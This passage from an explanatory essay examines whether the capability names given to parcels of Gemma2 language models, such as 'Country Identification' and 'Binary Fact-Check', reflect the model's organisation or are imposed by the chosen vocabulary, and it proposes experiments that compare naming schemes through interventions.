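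The descriptions bring in more categories because GPT-OSS-20B wrote them after seeing which datasets activated each parcel, and researchers had built those datasets to test abilities such as fact-checking or moral judgment. The model also had to name a function, so it was likely to assign one even to a parcel that detects a writing style. GPT-OSS-20B then helped to test the descriptions and match them across models, so any bias in how it processes text could affect the writing, testing and matching. To guard against this, three people checked a sample of 60 parcel descriptions and 100 matched pairs. However, a person who finds a description faithful to the examples may find a rival description equally faithful.

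Sun and colleagues took their last set of labels from education. They arranged the 45 capabilities in four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals by complexity. For the first three levels, the descriptions of parcels were significantly more similar to their own level's description than to the others. This isn't surprising, because similar wording was half the basis for linking parcels to capabilities.

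Sun and colleagues also tested the hierarchy by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. Models were better at answering questions that combined two facts if their training included questions about single facts, even compared with models trained on the same number of examples, all of the harder kind. This shows that looking up facts helps a model learn to combine them, but the experiment didn't use parcels or test the application level, so it doesn't show that the parcels of Gemma2-2B form four levels.

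The 46-task study took its four domains from neuroscience, which assigns each to a network in the human brain. It assigned formal reasoning to the multiple-demand network, which Assem and colleagues found active in all three of their executive tasks. "Formal reasoning" is therefore only one possible name for what that network does. The study had no domain for working memory or decision-making, so its clustering could not have found either. Even the formal–functional division requires choices. Hanna and colleagues counted knowing that roses are flowers as formal, because it concerns word meaning, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France as functional. When they clustered tasks by overlap, the roses task was grouped with functional tasks.

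### Trying another vocabulary

Another vocabulary could probably produce a map that passes many of the same tests. One parcel in Gemma2-2B is named "Binary Fact-Check". If most of the fact-checking datasets ask yes-or-no questions, someone who classified parts by the form of the text might call it "yes-or-no answers" and predict its activity just as well. The predictions would differ only for fact-checking that doesn't use yes-or-no questions, or for yes-or-no questions that don't involve fact-checking.

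To test whether a parcel is involved in checking facts or in giving yes-or-no answers, an experimenter could give the model four kinds of task. Two would require it to check a claim, and it would answer yes or no in one and explain the answer in a paragraph in the other. The other two would require the same forms of answer but no checking, such as repeating a "yes" or a paragraph from earlier in the prompt. If suppressing the parcel impaired both kinds of checking and neither kind of repetition, "fact-check" would be the better name. If it impaired both kinds of yes-or-no answer, the name should describe the form of the answer.

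The same approach could compare entire vocabularies. One team would describe the parcels using the 45 capabilities, another using psychologists' terms, and a third using only topics and text forms. Before any parcels were suppressed, each team would predict how much suppressing each one would reduce accuracy on a set of new tasks. These tasks would have to combine topics, forms and functions in ways the original datasets didn't. A fourth set of predictions, made from descriptions shuffled among parcels, would show how well a team could do by guessing which tasks lose accuracy easily whichever parcel is suppressed.

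If predictions of the effects of interventions were clearly better with the capability names than with the other names, the objection that people had merely imposed them would be much weaker. A tie would mean that the names were interchangeable for this purpose. Either way, all the teams would be naming the same 270 parcels, so the experiment would also need a second map, built from different datasets, to test whether the divisions themselves depended on the starting vocabulary.

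### Prediction with and without names

Defenders of such maps can point out that they are already useful. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of parcels and capabilities and on how they varied together. Given a false answer and a true one, it rated the false one more suspicious 68% of the time in Gemma2-2B and 84% in Gemma2-9B-IT, averaged over six datasets, and it outperformed several standard methods. Steering selected parcels raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%.

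The 270 parcels also predicted brain activity better than the model's ordinary activity, which has 2,304 dimensions. In data from people listening to stories in a scanner, predictions from the parcels had an average correlation of 0.407 with activity in ten language-related areas, compared with 0.367 for predictions from the model's ordinary activity.

Most of this success doesn't depend on the names. Renaming "Country Identification" to "Parcel 23" wouldn't change the brain predictions or the steering. It would change the detector slightly, because the links between parcels and capabilities were based on the descriptions. These results support the grouping of features, and would support it equally with other names.

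One result, on decision-making, did rely on the names. In the two-step task, people make two choices in a row, and the first affects the options for the second. A standard model assumes that people mix planning with habits learned from reward. GPT-5.2 proposed improvements to this model, either from people's choices alone or from those choices plus summaries of which parcels and capabilities were active when Gemma2-2B simulated the task. On a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, the standard model scored 268.77, the version based on choices alone 268.73, and the version that also used the summaries 262.45. The ranking was the same in a second dataset.

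Here the descriptions seem to have given GPT-5.2 useful ideas, such as relying less on planning when the effects of a choice are uncertain. But the comparison version had no other text in their place, so any text that led GPT-5.2 to consider uncertainty and changes of strategy might have helped as much. Repeating the search with shuffled parcel names would show how much the correct names contributed.

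Critics think that names like these encourage people to see human concepts in a model. According to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, features and circuits are simplified stand-ins for a model that can be valuable for analysis and debugging, but it is a problem when people mistake the abstractions that make them readable for the model's own concepts. The paper contrasts a chatbot with a clinic's scoring rule, in which an elevated blood test always adds one point and a patient with two points gets an urgent review. The clinic's staff know exactly what changing one entry will do. People can't tell from the name "Legal-Moral Evaluation" exactly what changing that parcel will do.

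Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, add that layers, attention heads and patterns of activity don't map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory. A model and a person can solve the same task by different means. For example, most people copying a login code have to keep repeating it to themselves, whereas a language model can attend to the digits in its prompt whenever it needs them. Calling the attention heads that do this "working memory" would wrongly suggest that the model needs to rehearse the code.

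Sun and colleagues accept this point. They write that a task that tests memory in people may test only retrieval from the prompt in a model, and they define capabilities by the tasks used to test language models, not as counterparts of human faculties. This makes the labels easier to defend but weakens the claim that NeuroCogMap reveals "cognitive organization". Shah and colleagues think the gap can be bridged, and they recommend comparing models and ablating components to find out which computations a model needs to reproduce a human pattern of successes and errors.

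Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a model by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so different vocabularies for its parts may be best for different purposes. A map of the parts could be good enough to flag suspicious answers but a poor guide to what happens when someone edits the model.

### Suppressing a shared part

The "Country Identification" parcel is an example of what can go wrong with such labels. Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. The parcel was much more active in the false answers, by 39.28 on their scale. An engineer who wanted fewer false answers might suppress it and expect no harm beyond making the model worse at naming countries.

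On NQ-Open, a set of straightforward factual questions, the same parcel was more active in the *true* answers, by 39.66. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors on TruthfulQA come from recalling associations without checking them, while errors on NQ-Open come from failing to coordinate the recall of facts. If the parcel contributes to recall in both cases, suppressing it could prevent some misconceptions but also make the model worse at ordinary questions. The engineer couldn't foresee this from the name "Country Identification", which describes the parcel's subject matter but not any role in recall. These results are only differences in activity, so finding out whether suppression does this damage would require testing it on both datasets.

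The 46-task study measured side effects of this kind. Disrupting neurons selected for physical reasoning reduced accuracy in the other domains by 4.1% on average, about a quarter of the reduction on other physical tasks. That average could still include a large loss on one task. Before suppressing a part because of its label, an engineer would need to measure the effect on every other task that matters, including those that seem unrelated to the label.
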